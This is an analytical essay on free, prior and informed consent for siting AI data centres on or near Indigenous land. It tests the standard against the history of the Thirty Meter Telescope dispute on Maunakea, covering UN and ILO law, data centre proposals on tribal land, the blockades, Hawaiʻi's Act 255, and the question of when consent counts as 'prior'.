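# Free, prior and informed consent for siting AI data centres, tested on the Maunakea telescope dispute

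## Free, prior and informed consent, and how large facilities are sited

Free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) is a human rights standard for decisions about Indigenous peoples' lands. A people gives this consent when it agrees to a project without coercion, before anyone has approved the project, and with enough information to judge it. It may also refuse. Many of the arguments about FPIC have concerned mines and other extractive projects, but the standard also applies to observatories. The long dispute over the Thirty Meter Telescope on Maunakea, a mountain in Hawaiʻi, is a hard test of it, and AI data centres are a newer test. In July 2026, at a meeting of the UN's expert body on Indigenous rights, Indigenous leaders, government representatives and experts called for data centre projects to comply with FPIC, the environmental news site Mongabay reported.

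### The Declaration and the Convention

The fullest statement of the standard is the UN General Assembly's *United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples* (2007). Three of its articles matter most for anyone who wants to build on land. Article 19 requires states to consult and cooperate in good faith with an Indigenous people, through the people's own representative institutions, to obtain its free, prior and informed consent before adopting laws or administrative decisions that may affect that people. Article 32(2) requires the same before a state approves any project affecting a people's lands, territories or other resources. Article 28 gives a people the right to redress for traditional land that was taken, occupied, used or damaged without its consent. Redress means the return of the land where that is possible and fair compensation where it is not.

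Articles 19 and 32 impose duties on states. They don't directly bind a company planning a data centre, though a lender can impose such a duty by contract. The International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's arm for lending to private business, asks for free, prior and informed consent (FPIC) when a project stands on land under traditional ownership or customary use.

The Declaration is a resolution of the UN General Assembly, not a treaty that binds the states that ratify it. In the preamble, the United Nations proclaimed it "a standard of achievement". It passed by 143 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. The United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, all countries with large Indigenous land claims, voted against it. They have since reversed their position, according to UN DESA's *Adoption of the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples* (2021). When the United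 States did so in 2010, its government granted the Declaration "moral and political force" but called it "not legally binding or a statement of current international law", in a statement reprinted in the Advisory Council on Historic Preservation's *United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples Background*.

*Free, prior and informed consent* (2018), a study by the UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, disputes that last point. It argues that the Declaration created no new rights and that the articles on consent apply rights already in binding treaties, namely the two international covenants on human rights and the convention against racial discrimination. If so, a state that ignores consent may be breaking a treaty it has ratified. The Expert Mechanism advises the Human Rights Council, and its reading does not bind American courts, but some judges elsewhere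 have come close to it. In 2014 the Supreme Court of Belize, referring to Article 32, found that the government had acted unlawfully by granting concessions before it had consent.

The other text is older and binding, but it requires less. The International Labour Organization, the UN agency for labour standards, adopted its Convention 169 on Indigenous and tribal peoples in 1989. Under Article 6, a government considering a measure that may directly affect such a people must consult it in good faith, "with the objective of achieving agreement or consent". The article requires the government to seek agreement but not to reach it. The drafters also avoided the issue of self-determination. According to the advocacy organisation Cultural Survival, a footnote limits the meaning of "peoples" in the Convention because the ILO held that this larger issue was a matter for the UN.

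The Convention binds only the states that have ratified it. The Dutch government's treaty database, under *Convention concerning Indigenous and Tribal Peoples in Independent Countries*, listed 24 of them in June 2026. Fifteen are in Latin America and the Caribbean, and none of the four countries that voted against the Declaration is on the list. In 2025 the Anacé people of north-eastern Brazil asked federal authorities to cancel a $10 billion TikTok data centre on their land, saying the project had violated their right to consultation. They can invoke the Convention because Brazil has ratified it. An Indigenous people in Arizona or Hawaiʻi has to rely instead on domestic law, any older treaties of its own, and the political weight of the Declaration.

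### Why a neighbour's right to be heard is something else

People who live beside a proposed data centre can usually speak at a zoning hearing and later vote against the councillors if they dislike the outcome. The UN Expert Mechanism, by contrast, derives FPIC from self-determination, the right of a people to govern itself and control its own resources. Colonised nations invoked the same right to recover their resources. On this view, an Indigenous people gives consent as one political community dealing with another. The practice is older than the UN, and the Mechanism finds references to consent in nineteenth-century treaties, including the 1868 Treaty of Fort Laramie between the United States and the Oceti Sakowin, or Sioux.

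FPIC also stems from the taking of Indigenous land, which colonial governments justified with doctrines under which its inhabitants could not really own it. The first purpose the Mechanism gives for consent is to restore control over land and resources. In its view, FPIC requires the right to be consulted, the right to take part in the decision, and the right to hold the land, and does not exist if any of the three is missing. A hearing for neighbours offers the first right and perhaps part of the second.

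The right to free, prior and informed consent belongs to a people, so no individual member can exercise it. The Muscogee (Creek) Nation in Oklahoma had bought 5,500 acres for farming and food security, and some citizens objected to a plan to rezone the land. They had to persuade their National Council, which voted the plan down in November 2025.

The Mechanism describes a sliding scale, on which a project likely to have a significant, direct impact on a people's lives, land or resources needs their consent and a project with a smaller impact requires less. A UN Human Rights Council document extends FPIC beyond mining to other industrial activity that affects Indigenous rights to land and culture, which is broad enough to include a data centre. But harm alone does not create a right to FPIC. A rancher and a Navajo family on either side of a reservation boundary may hear the same fans and worry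 about the same wells, yet under the Declaration only the family's people has a claim to be asked for consent. That can look unfair to the rancher. The usual justification is that the rancher belongs to the public whose officials are deciding, while the Navajo Nation is a separate government with no vote in the county's decision and a history of losing land to such decisions. This justification does not automatically apply to host communities that are not Indigenous, so anyone who wants to extend FPIC to them needs a further argument.

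### AI data centres and the search for power

A data centre is a building full of computers that store data and run software for people elsewhere. An AI data centre holds chips specialised for building and running AI models, and it differs from conventional centres mainly in scale. According to International Energy Agency figures reported by Mongabay, a conventional centre draws around 10 to 25 megawatts, while a large AI centre draws 100 megawatts or more, as much as 100,000 households. Some proposed centres are ten times that size. The industry calls the biggest sites "hyperscale".

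A training cluster is a large group of linked AI chips that work together to train a model. The chips constantly exchange partial results, so they usually sit on one campus or on a few joined by very fast connections. A company that answers users' questions has some reason to build near cities, but one that trains models can build wherever it finds enough electricity, because no user is waiting for a reply from a model still in training. It therefore has more sites to choose from and, in principle, can more easily accept a community's refusal.

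Developers therefore look for large parcels with power on site or nearby, and then for fibre-optic cable and water. KSL's *World's largest data center campus could be coming to central Utah* describes two proposed campuses in the state. The backers of one promote its energy resources, and the backers of the other promote its six long-haul fibre routes and water for cooling.

Tribal land in the United States often fits the description. Tana Fitzpatrick of the University of Oklahoma, a member of the Crow Tribe, told States Newsroom (*Developers eye Native nations, tribal communities for new data center projects*) that the history of treaties and removals has probably left it less built up than other land. Tribes also govern themselves and need not follow every state rule, which adds to the attraction for developers. A speaker at a federal webinar, quoted by KNPR (2026), said that tribes can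 often issue permits faster than states or cities, and that a gigawatt-scale gas plant that California would not allow could be built on trust land, which the federal government holds for a tribe. But the Payne Institute's *The Future of AI Runs Through Indian Country*, which favours such projects, cites research that tribal energy projects can face up to 49 federal approval steps unless a tribe's own energy organisation leads the permitting. Ashley Leitka of Honor the Earth, an Indigenous-led environmental group, says that as towns tighten their rules, companies hope tribes will be more lenient.

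Tribes have taken different positions on data centres. Turtle Talk's *Data Centers in Indian Country* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the Cherokee Nation was banning hyperscale centres on tribally owned and trust lands, while the Colusa Indian Community in California was planning an AI and energy campus on its own. The Forest County Potawatomi have run a commercial data centre on trust land in Milwaukee since 2013.

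### Counting the proposals

The number of projects at stake is hard to establish. Most published figures come from a crowd-sourced map maintained by Honor the Earth, but the figures differ. In February 2026, IC Magazine's *Indigenous Peoples Push Back as Data Centers Expand Across North America* (2026) cited the map for at least 37 proposed centres "on or near Indigenous land" in the United States, in addition to those the article had already discussed. In April, Krystal Two Bulls, the group's executive director, spoke in Democracy Now!'s *Data Colonialism* (2026) of about 103 to 160 proposed hyperscale centres "on Native lands", while the programme's introduction to the interview gave a figure of over 100 projects on "tribal and rural lands". In July, The Next Web's *AI's land rush is reaching Native American reservations* described the hundred-odd projects as "on or near tribal territory".

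Different sources describe what looks like the same hundred projects as on Native land, near it, or partly just rural. Some of the rise since February may be real growth or volunteers catching up, and some probably comes from counting a wider category of projects. On *No Data Centers on Native Land*, the campaign page for the map, Honor the Earth promises to follow "proposed and expanding" centres but gives no total. The published counts also don't set a distance for "near". One entry is a Microsoft proposal in Fernley, Nevada, about ten minutes' drive from the Pyramid Lake Paiute Reservation. Secrecy, however, lowers the count. Two Bulls says that companies often ask tribal leaders to sign non-disclosure agreements before they mention a data centre at all, and a project nobody has heard of is not on the map. "Several dozen on or near Indigenous land" is a fair reading of the evidence, while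 "over 100" is safe to say only if rural land is included.

Sites "on" and "near" tribal land also differ legally. A tribe owns and regulates its own land, so it can refuse a facility there outright, as the Cherokee Nation has. If the site is a mile outside the boundary, the tribe can do little more than object.

### From shortlist to removal

Developers tend to site large facilities, whether telescopes or data centres, through the same process, which begins with a shortlist. Gordon Baier, who plans a combined power and industrial complex near Holbrook, Arizona, spent almost a decade assessing about 30 locations, cut them to ten and ranked Holbrook first, according to White in *Massive data center and energy complex coming to Holbrook*. At this stage, the developer has paid for studies but can still drop any one site cheaply.

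Next the developer secures land, sometimes by buying or leasing it outright but often through an option, a paid right to buy or lease it by a certain date. On the Fort Yuma Reservation, where Arizona and California meet Mexico, the Quechan tribal council announced in spring 2026 that it was considering a lease of nearly 1,000 acres for a 200-megawatt AI centre and a solar farm. inewsource (2026) reported that tribal members had already suspected private talks.

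At about the same time, the developer asks the grid operator how much power the site can have and when, and asks a supplier or agency for water. Engineers then study what new lines and substations the load would need. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Beyond Land Leases* (2026), a fact sheet for tribes weighing such offers, lists water, transmission, grid connection and fibre among the things to consider. Much of this work is specific to one site, so a developer who moves has to repeat it.

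Environmental review may follow or run alongside. Officials or consultants set out the likely effects on water, air, wildlife and cultural places, and some laws require them to compare alternatives. The amount of review depends heavily on whose land the project uses and whether a federal agency has a decision to make. Permits come next, including any rezoning, and several authorities may share the decision. Tucson's city council rejected Project Blue, a $3.6 billion complex, in August 2025, while the board of surrounding Pima County approved the land sale and the rezoning. Deseret News (2026) reported that opponents have sued the county, alleging that it hid the project's purpose.

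Construction starts once the permits are granted. The facility can then operate for decades, with new equipment replacing old in the same buildings. When it closes, someone has to remove it and restore the land, or find another use for the site.

Each step adds to the developer's sunk commitment, the money, land or reputation already committed to a site, and makes a refusal harder to accept. Article 32(2) sets its deadline at approval, which comes fairly late in this sequence. The UN Expert Mechanism reads "prior" more strictly and wants Indigenous peoples involved while a project is still a concept, before anyone has settled the crucial details. The Seminole Nation of Oklahoma went further in March 2026, when it passed a moratorium that bars even inquiries and discussions about data centres, so a developer cannot properly put Seminole land on a shortlist.

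In practice, Bixcul and Chakma argue in *Indigenous Peoples and the Mineral Footprint of Artificial Intelligence*, developers and officials treat Indigenous peoples as "stakeholders to be consulted after key decisions have already been made". They write as advocates and don't count how often this happens, but Page, a small city in northern Arizona, fits their description. Circle of Blue and States Newsroom report that in October 2025 its council approved the sale of 500 acres for a one-gigawatt data centre. The land borders the LeChee Chapter of the Navajo Nation, whose leaders began to take notice after the deal and passed a resolution against it. By then the city had chosen the land and found a buyer at $7 million. The developer could still give LeChee full information, apply no pressure and wait for an answer before applying for any permits. It could then say that it had asked before approval.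 Does it matter that this request would come after the site was fixed, rather than while Page was still one of several possible sites?

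## The Maunakea telescope dispute from 1968 to December 2026

The state of Hawaiʻi leased the summit of Maunakea to its university as a site for telescopes in 1968. About a dozen observatories stood there by 2009, when astronomers chose it for the Thirty Meter Telescope (TMT). The people who blocked the road in 2015 and 2019 objected to the earlier use of the mountain for telescopes as well as to the TMT.

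### The mountain and the state's title to it

Maunakea is a 13,803-foot volcano on Hawaiʻi Island. In one traditional story, retold by Civil Beat, it is the firstborn son of Wākea, the sky father, and Papa, the earth mother, from whom the Hawaiian people also descend. The mountain is also an elder sibling of the Hawaiian people in the Kumulipo, a chant about the origins of the world. *A Native Hawaiian-led summary of the current impact* (Kahanamoku, Alegado and colleagues, 2020) describes Maunakea as a place of worship, an ancestor and a *piko*, or navel, of the Hawaiian nation. It also describes *aloha ʻāina*, a family love of the land that carries a duty to look after it. A promise to build carefully will not much reassure people who think of the summit as an elder brother. The paper was written by nine scientists, most of them Native Hawaiian or Indigenous, who want work on the Thirty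 Meter Telescope (TMT) to stop unless Native Hawaiians consent to it.

The state's title to the summit is itself a grievance. In 1893 the American minister to Hawaiʻi and US military officers conspired with American and European businessmen to overthrow Queen Liliʻuokalani, with the backing of armed US forces. The government that replaced her took the lands of the crown and the kingdom and ceded them to the United States at annexation in 1898, which is why they are called "ceded lands". Most of them, including the summit, went to Hawaiʻi when it became a state in 1959. The state holds them in trust, and whoever manages the summit has a trustee's duties, according to the *Complaint for Declaratory Judgement and Injunctive Relief* (2024), a lawsuit by the Office of Hawaiian Affairs, the state agency that serves Native Hawaiians.

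Article 28 of the UN Declaration, which gives a right to redress for land taken without consent, closely fits this history. The history also helps explain why many kiaʻi ("protectors", as opponents of the TMT call themselves) give so little weight to the telescope's permit, since state officials were the wrong people to ask for permission if the land was never rightly the state's.

### The lease, the audits and the Outriggers

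In 1964 the state legislature, wanting to help the American space programme, asked the governor to set aside land on the summit for astronomy. In 1968 the Board of Land and Natural Resources, which manages state land, leased the area to the University of Hawaiʻi, also a public agency. According to its *Annual Report on the Mauna Kea Lands* (2025), the university pays no rent and the lease ends on 31 December 2033. The university sublet sites to 11 organisations for nominal rent and a share of the observing time, under subleases that end on the same day. The mountain eventually had 13 telescope complexes. Twelve of them stood in a 525-acre astronomy precinct, according to a state audit summary reprinted in Hawai'i Free Press' *Mauna Kea Audit* (2014).

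Environmentalists and Native Hawaiians complained about how the university and the state managed Maunakea. State auditor Marion Higa's *Audit of the Management of Mauna Kea* (1998) supported much of their criticism, according to a library summary of the Sierra Club, Hawaii Chapter's *The legislative auditor's key findings* (1998). The university has not really disputed this. David Lassner, then its president, called the audit "a wake-up call" in Hawaii Business' *Who Should Manage and Protect Mauna Kea?* and listed the changes that followed, including a new management structure, several plans, and rangers on the mountain.

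Seven years later, Higa's *Follow-Up Audit of the Management of Mauna Kea* (2005) faulted the state for failing to enforce the conditions in the observatories' leases and permits, The Honolulu Advertiser reported. The state's land department had also never finished its plans for historic preservation and cultural management on the mountain. The third audit, the Hawaii State Auditor's *Follow-Up Audit of the Management of Mauna Kea* (2014), credited the university with progress but found that it still lacked critical rules. The regents, who govern the university, did not adopt rules for public and commercial activity until November 2019, four months after the second blockade began.

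Opponents had already stopped one project by then. NASA wanted to put up to six small "outrigger" telescopes around the two giant telescopes of the W. M. Keck Observatory, at a cost of $50 million. The Office of Hawaiian Affairs sued over the environmental review and won in federal court in July 2003. NASA then promised a full environmental impact statement, which was more than the judge had ordered, and Physics Today's *NASA decision could break Mauna Kea outrigger impasse* (2004) reported hopes that relations would improve. But other opponents challenged the state permit, and Judge Glenn Hara reversed it in August 2006. He ruled that the entire summit needed a management plan first, according to The Honolulu Advertiser's *Court revokes permit for 6 telescopes* (2006).

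By that time NASA had cancelled the Outriggers. Thompson (2006), in *Big Isle telescope projects at risk*, dates the cancellation to June and attributes it to the delays, while the Advertiser reports that NASA removed the money from its budget in February. In January 2007 the university's astronomy institute said it planned to drop the project as well. The Outriggers lost their funding while the legal dispute was still going on, and the same could yet happen to the TMT. In 2009 the land board adopted a plan for the whole summit, and the TMT's backers chose the mountain as their site.

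### The permit

The TMT would have a segmented mirror 30 metres across, nearly three times as wide as any now in use. Its owner is the TMT International Observatory (TIO), a partnership of the California Institute of Technology, the University of California, national science bodies in Japan, India and Canada, and an association of astronomers at 45 institutions. The partners chose Maunakea for its height and the steady air above it. Turbulence blurs starlight. Adaptive optics corrects the blur by reshaping a mirror many times a second, and it works best where there is little turbulence.

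The university applied to the land board for a permit in 2010. The process took about eight years and included two "contested cases", which are trial-like hearings where the parties call witnesses and question those called by the other side. The Hawaiʻi Supreme Court threw out the first permit in December 2015 and upheld a second in October 2018. The land board's decision on the second permit was 271 pages long and contained 1,070 findings of fact.

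The permit required the university to remove three telescopes permanently, as soon as reasonably possible, and to promise that nobody would build a new observatory on those sites. It also had to remove at least two more by the end of 2033. So far it has removed two, the Caltech Submillimeter Observatory and a teaching telescope called Hōkū Keʻa, both in 2024. A third, the United Kingdom Infra-Red Telescope, was due to end its scientific work on 15 September 2026, according to Maui Now's *UH continues decommissioning of UKIRT telescope; science operations to end this fall* (2026). The promise to leave the cleared sites empty was probably the most valuable of these conditions for people who minded the crowded summit more than any one telescope.

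### The blockades of 2015 and 2019

Kiaʻi shut down the TMT's groundbreaking ceremony in 2014. When construction crews tried to go up in April 2015, protesters blocked the road and police arrested 31 of them. Hundreds more demonstrated on the mountain and at the university's main campus in Honolulu, and Governor David Ige postponed the work. Scientific American's *Hawaiian Court Revokes Permit for Planned Mega-Telescope* reported that TIO had already cleared part of the site. The Supreme Court's first ruling then ruled out an early restart.

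The second attempt to start construction went worse for the state. With a valid permit in place, Ige closed the mountain to the public so that work could begin on 15 July 2019. Hundreds of people gathered at the base, and eight chained themselves to a cattle grate in the road. Others set up a *puʻuhonua*, a place of refuge, at a cinder cone called Puʻu Huluhulu. Then the *kūpuna*, respected elders, moved to the front of the line and officers began to arrest them.

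Accounts of those arrests differ on the date. Kahanamoku and colleagues count 33 arrests and date them to 16 July. *TMT Doubles Down On Mauna Kea, Declines Spain's $1B Proposal* (Dayton, 2026) includes a photograph of officers carrying away a protester, dated 17 July. The count of 33 comes from writers who sympathise with the kiaʻi, though they would have had little reason to understate it. Ige declared a state of emergency, which gave the police wider powers and raised the possibility of sending in the National Guard.

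The arrests of elders drew far more people to the mountain than the telescope had. Kahanamoku and colleagues report that 15,000 people visited the camp in August 2019. They compare this with about 8% of the island's population, but many visitors came from elsewhere, so the figure indicates the movement's appeal rather than the number of islanders who opposed the TMT. In October, more than 10,000 people marched through Honolulu. When the scientists wrote their paper, hundreds of people were still at the camp and the state had spent $11 million on security. Construction has not resumed since.

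The state had won in court nine months before the blockade began, so its legal right to let TIO build was as strong as it would ever be. It still could not get the trucks up the road without more spending and arrests than its governor would accept.

### Act 255 and the new authority

The Hawaii State Legislature's *Act 255* (2022) set up the Mauna Kea Stewardship and Oversight Authority (MKSOA) to manage the summit lands, at first jointly with the university and later alone. In its findings, the legislature regretted that Maunakea had come to stand for "a rigid dichotomy between culture and science" and hoped for a "mutual stewardship" of both.

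MKSOA has eleven voting members, and any decision needs six votes. The chair of the land board, the mayor of Hawaiʻi County and the chair of the university's regents each hold a seat or send someone in their place. The governor appoints the other eight members, and the state senate confirms them. Three of the eight bring expertise in land management, education and business, and one comes from a list drawn up by the observatories. One must be a lineal descendant of someone who practised Native Hawaiian customs tied to the mountain, and one must be a recognised practitioner of Native Hawaiian customs. The governor picks the last two from lists drawn up by the leaders of the two houses of the legislature.

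This gave some of the telescope's opponents real power. Leaders of the 2019 protests were in line for seats on the first board, and cultural experts who had only advised the summit's managers would now have a vote, according to Civil Beat's *New Mauna Kea Stewards Will Need To Balance Astronomy And Cultural Values* (2022). In August 2025 the members included Lanakila Mangauil in the practitioner's seat, Pomai Bertelmann as lineal descendant and Rich Matsuda for the observatories, with John Komeiji as chair, according to the authority's *Mauna Kea Stewardship & Oversight Authority Board Members* (2025).

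But MKSOA is a state agency, and state politicians choose its members. Neither of the two customary seats belongs to a Native Hawaiian organisation, and the Office of Hawaiian Affairs, which has no seat, has challenged the law in court, as Big Island Now's *Governor reappoints 4 individuals to Mauna Kea Stewardship and Oversight Authority* (2024) reported. Act 255 also makes support for astronomy state policy and directs MKSOA to negotiate agreements that promote it. The board may cap the number of observatories and prefer old sites to untouched ground, but it would find it much harder to decide that all the telescopes should go.

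Under Act 255, MKSOA was to take full control on 1 July 2028. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Act 053* (2026), which Governor Josh Green signed on 27 May 2026, moved the date to 1 December 2029. It also added that if MKSOA fails to adopt a management plan before 30 June 2028, or fails to send draft rules to the governor before 31 December 2029, the law that created it lapses and the university regains control of the mountain. The state keeps title to the land in any case.

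The new deadlines conflict with how MKSOA wanted to work. In November 2025 it told the university that lease talks had to wait until MKSOA had finished its plan and built trust with the community. By February 2026 its consultants had met about 1,300 people on five islands, according to the Maunakea Stewardship and Oversight Authority's *Public Meeting Minutes* (2026). The university worried about the leases expiring, because observatories with no lease beyond 2033 would need to start dismantling by 2028 at the latest. Some had already cut back their investment. Act 53 eases that pressure by letting MKSOA extend existing leases and subleases for up to ten years, with no environmental review of the extension. MKSOA must do this under new management, since its first executive director, John De Fries, retired at the end of July, according to Maui Now's *Mauna Kea Stewardship and Oversight Authority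 Board accepts retirement of executive director* (2026).

### The money runs short

During the delay, the TMT's estimated cost rose from an initial $1.4 billion to the current $3 billion. TIO hoped that the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of American astronomy, would cover a large part of it. In 2024 NSF said it could realistically afford only one of two giant telescopes, the TMT or the Giant Magellan Telescope in Chile. In May 2025 it chose the Giant Magellan Telescope in its budget request for the following fiscal year.

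Healani Sonoda-Pale, a Native Hawaiian activist, called this a win for Hawaiians in an interview with the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, but she doubted that Hawaiian objections had much to do with it. The Trump administration was trying to cut NSF's budget by 56%, and NSF called two telescopes "unaffordable". It also said that only the Chilean project had assurances that it could finish its design without more federal money. NSF's choice was not a verdict on consent, though the blockade may have mattered indirectly by keeping the TMT off its site for six years while costs rose.

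Civil Beat reports that TIO is now about $1 billion short. Brestovansky (2026), in *Thirty Meter Telescope could be moved, project leader says*, puts the funding gap left by NSF at $1.6 billion. The lower figure looks safer, because Civil Beat gives $1.6 billion as the cap NSF had considered for the whole American giant-telescope programme, which also includes the telescope in Chile.

### What the telescope's supporters say

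Supporters also responded to NSF's decision by restating what Hawaiʻi stood to lose. Kimo Alameda, the mayor of Hawaiʻi County and a member of MKSOA's board, said he backed the TMT "to help Hawaiians and to help Hawaii". He spoke of decades of union work for carpenters, electricians, ironworkers and labourers, and of revenue that could go to Hawaiian-language immersion schools, charter schools and homestead programmes. US Representative Jill Tokuda argued that the island needed the telescope to diversify its economy. She also warned that future partners and government funders would grow wary of Hawaiʻi if it could not reach agreement on a project like this one.

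Alameda also argued that without the TMT, "there's no motivation for decommissioning" the older telescopes. The TMT's permit gives his argument some support, because it required the university to remove five of them. A Hawaiian who wants fewer buildings on the summit could reasonably prefer nine telescopes, including the TMT, to a dozen ageing ones without it. However, the university has maintained its commitment to a maximum of nine working observatories after 2033 even while the TMT has stalled, so removing the older telescopes may depend less on the TMT than he fears.

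Supporters can also point out that TIO went through two contested cases and two appeals to the state's highest court and came out with a valid permit. It has put $5.5 million into the THINK Fund, which supports science education and community groups on the island. By the university's figures, astronomy was worth about $221 million to the state's economy in 2019, with nearly half of that on Hawaiʻi Island. In the supporters' view, opponents had years of hearings in which to make their case and lost under the same rules as everyone else. Kealoha Pisciotta, a former telescope employee who became a leader of the opposition, also appealed to the law when she told Civil Beat, "The law is still on our side. And it's for everyone, not just Hawaiians."

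Some Native Hawaiians favour the telescope. Kahanamoku and colleagues, who do not, accept that their community "is not of one mind". They write that supporters of Imua TMT, a pro-telescope group, hope for education and jobs that the islands could not otherwise offer. Polls have differed widely on how many Hawaiians agree. Many people probably have mixed feelings, like Dakota Lee, a 23-year-old Native Hawaiian from Hilo, who told the Tribune-Herald that building on such a sacred place had been very hard on the community but that he was sad about the lost funding. He thought the university had "handled things poorly" by not listening enough.

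### A second site on the same mountain

After losing NSF's support, TIO began asking about other sites. Spain had offered money to bring the telescope to La Palma, in the Canary Islands. In Hawaiʻi, TIO told MKSOA in September 2025 that it was open to using the former site of the Caltech Submillimeter Observatory. On 2 October, TIO's chairs wrote to the university to ask what permits and type of lease this would require, and how long they would take.

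Green and all four members of Hawaiʻi's congressional delegation replied on 24 October. They urged TIO to consider a reused site, citing a request from the Hawaiʻi community, and promised to work with MKSOA and the university on a clear procedure. MKSOA's board received hundreds of pages of testimony when it discussed the letter in November. Brestovansky reports that most of the testimony opposed the TMT wherever it was built, which casts some doubt on how much of the community had made the request.

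By February 2026 Congress had passed, and the president had signed, a spending law that directed NSF to advance both giant telescopes to final design review at no further cost to the government. In April the TMT's project manager, Fengchuan Liu, told MKSOA's board that building on the Caltech site was feasible. Space would be tight, because the TMT's planned footprint, with its dome, support buildings and parking, is about five acres, and the old observatory took up three-quarters of an acre. Liu suggested moving the plant that recoats the mirror segments down to sea level. The site lies in a dip, so the wind would behave differently there, but the telescope would be harder to see from around the island.

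Opponents replied on 16 June 2026, when Puʻuhonua o Puʻuhuluhulu, the group named after the 2019 camp, served TIO with a notice to cease and desist and a petition with more than 500,000 signatures. The petition shows wide opposition, but it isn't evidence of local opinion because it has well over twice as many signatures as the island has people. In the notice, the group raised the constitutional rights of Native Hawaiian practitioners and said of the harm that "No mitigation efforts or strategies could lessen these impacts", according to Maui Now's *Notice to Cease and Desist pursuit of TMT construction on Maunakea* (2026). On that view, moving the telescope to previously used ground does very little to address the objection, which is to any further building on the mountain.

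The kiaʻi also had legal arguments. They had recently won a state Supreme Court case about who controls the summit road, and the ruling could make it harder to bring up heavy equipment. Another ruling requires a study of the effects on cultural resources, which TIO had not completed. NSF must consult people about historic and sacred places before it funds construction. It held three public meetings on the island in 2022, but by the end of 2025 it had set no date for continuing the process.

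In July Spain's science ministry offered TIO's board €400 million towards construction and another €600 million in loans, which on paper would have more than covered the gap. TIO turned it down in September. Radio Televisión Canaria's *Desestimada La Palma para la instalación del Telescopio de Treinta Metros* (2026) reported on 18 September that TIO had ruled out La Palma and kept Hawaiʻi as its priority. Kerry Slater, TIO's chief of staff, said only that the partners "did not reach consensus on the financing structure". As Dayton notes, this does not strictly exclude the Canaries, but it leaves Maunakea without a serious rival.

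The university's own master plan for the mountain had barred new telescopes on cleared sites, in line with the promise in the TMT permit. On 19 November 2026 the regents removed that bar by amending the plan to give priority to reusing old sites over building on undisturbed land. They kept the limit of nine observatories by the end of 2033. MKSOA had adopted a similar principle a week earlier. During the public comment period the university had said that the change called for no new development, according to Maui Now's *Public invited to comment on UH Maunakea Master Plan update* (2026). That is accurate, since the amendment approves no building and any project would still need its own permits. But UH News' *UH regents amend Maunakea Master Plan to prioritize reuse of observatory sites* (2026) linked the vote to the October 2025 letter about the TMT, which appears to be the only telescope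 waiting for such a site. Dayton (2026), in *Thirty Meter Telescope Gets New Life With Hawaiʻi Regents' Vote*, expected that the vote could set off more protests.

The Caltech site, where the TMT may be built, appears to be one of the three that the university promised to leave empty in exchange for the TMT's permit. Supporters can fairly say that building there would spare five acres of untouched summit and that Act 255 allows it. People who accepted the original bargain might still feel that the university had taken back part of what it promised them.

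Reuse also has a timing problem. Act 255 forbids new leases on the mountain until the handover, now set for December 2029. Act 53 allows extensions of existing leases, and TIO has a sublease for its original site, but moving to another site might count as a new lease. When Liu spoke to MKSOA in April, he did not know whether a move would need a new permit or environmental study. It would need a unanimous vote of TIO's board. The university has stopped charging TIO rent because TIO cannot reach the land it leases.

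On 2 December 2026, NSF announced that the TMT would advance to its Final Design Phase, in which a project prepares a construction-ready plan. NSF cited a year of progress on technical, financial, governance and site questions. TIO is not currently asking for funding. It must meet quarterly milestones to stay in the phase, and NSF will also assess its progress on permits, environmental compliance and community engagement before the final review. A project that passes the review may advance to construction but is not guaranteed to. As of late November, TIO's board had not decided which of the two sites on Maunakea it wanted to build on.

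## What "prior" means: consent before or after a site is chosen

Consent is prior to a decision if the people concerned can give or refuse it before anyone makes that decision, and if a refusal would change the outcome. A company that asks for consent in March but will start building in April whatever the answer does not meet this definition, even though it asks before it builds.

The definition doesn't specify which decision has to wait for consent. The deadline could be, for example, before the developer draws up a shortlist, acquires land, gets a permit or starts construction. Article 32(2) of the UN Declaration refers to the approval of a project, which most naturally means the permit, but many projects need several approvals. The TMT needed a permit from the land board and a sublease from the university, and it would need a decision from NSF to get federal construction money. These decisions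 fall years apart, and a government could claim to respect Article 32 by asking for consent just before the last one. It makes more sense to require consent before the first approval that ties the state to a site, because officials who have given one approval find it awkward to refuse the next.

Many advocates and the UN Expert Mechanism want the deadline for consent to be earlier than any approval. Kahanamoku and colleagues ask astronomers to include Indigenous voices in the earliest stages of a project's design and to accept that the answer may be "no deal".

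| Deadline | What a refusal can still change | When it passed for the TMT |
|---|---|---|
| Before the shortlist | The region, the site, the design and whether to build at all | 2009 at the latest, when the TMT's backers chose Maunakea |
| Before anyone acquires the land | The site, at the price of some wasted studies | 1968, when the university leased the summit |
| Before the permit | The design and conditions, and the site if the developer is willing to start again | February 2011, and again in September 2017 |
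| Before construction | Mostly the starting date | 2015 at the latest, when TIO had already cleared part of the site |

On Maunakea the deadlines for prior consent passed out of order, because a site was marked out before the mountain was chosen. The university had held the land for 41 years when the TMT's backers chose the mountain. Its 2000 master plan had already set aside "Area E", on the north-west slope below the summit ridge, for a very large telescope, and the backers began to assess that area in 2008. *In the Matter of Contested Case Hearing re Conservation District Use Application* (McKenna, 2018), the state Supreme Court's ruling on the second permit, lists the reasons for the choice. Area E is far from known historic and cultural sites, hard to see from the most sensitive parts of the summit, sheltered from some of the wind, and poor habitat for a rare insect, the wēkiu bug. A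 telescope there would also be less likely to block the view of the existing ones. So the planners did consider Hawaiian culture when they placed the telescope, but they made that judgement themselves, before anyone applied for a permit.

### The 2015 ruling

The court's first ruling, in December 2015, turned on the difference between acting before a permit and acting before construction.

The university applied for the permit in September 2010. The land board held two public hearings that December, at which 84 people spoke, and at least six people or groups asked for a contested case, which is a hearing run like a trial. The board considered the application on 25 February 2011. It asked speakers to keep to five minutes each, approved the permit unanimously, and then voted unanimously to hold a contested case. One condition of the permit barred construction until that hearing was over.

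Kealoha Pisciotta, an opponent, had warned the board that this was like "a Judge ruling before he has the evidence". After the vote she asked how the board would prevent construction, and whether it would rescind the permit if the hearing officer disagreed. The chair pointed to the condition and said there were no bulldozers up there. The hearing took seven days in 2011, and the board confirmed the permit in April 2013.

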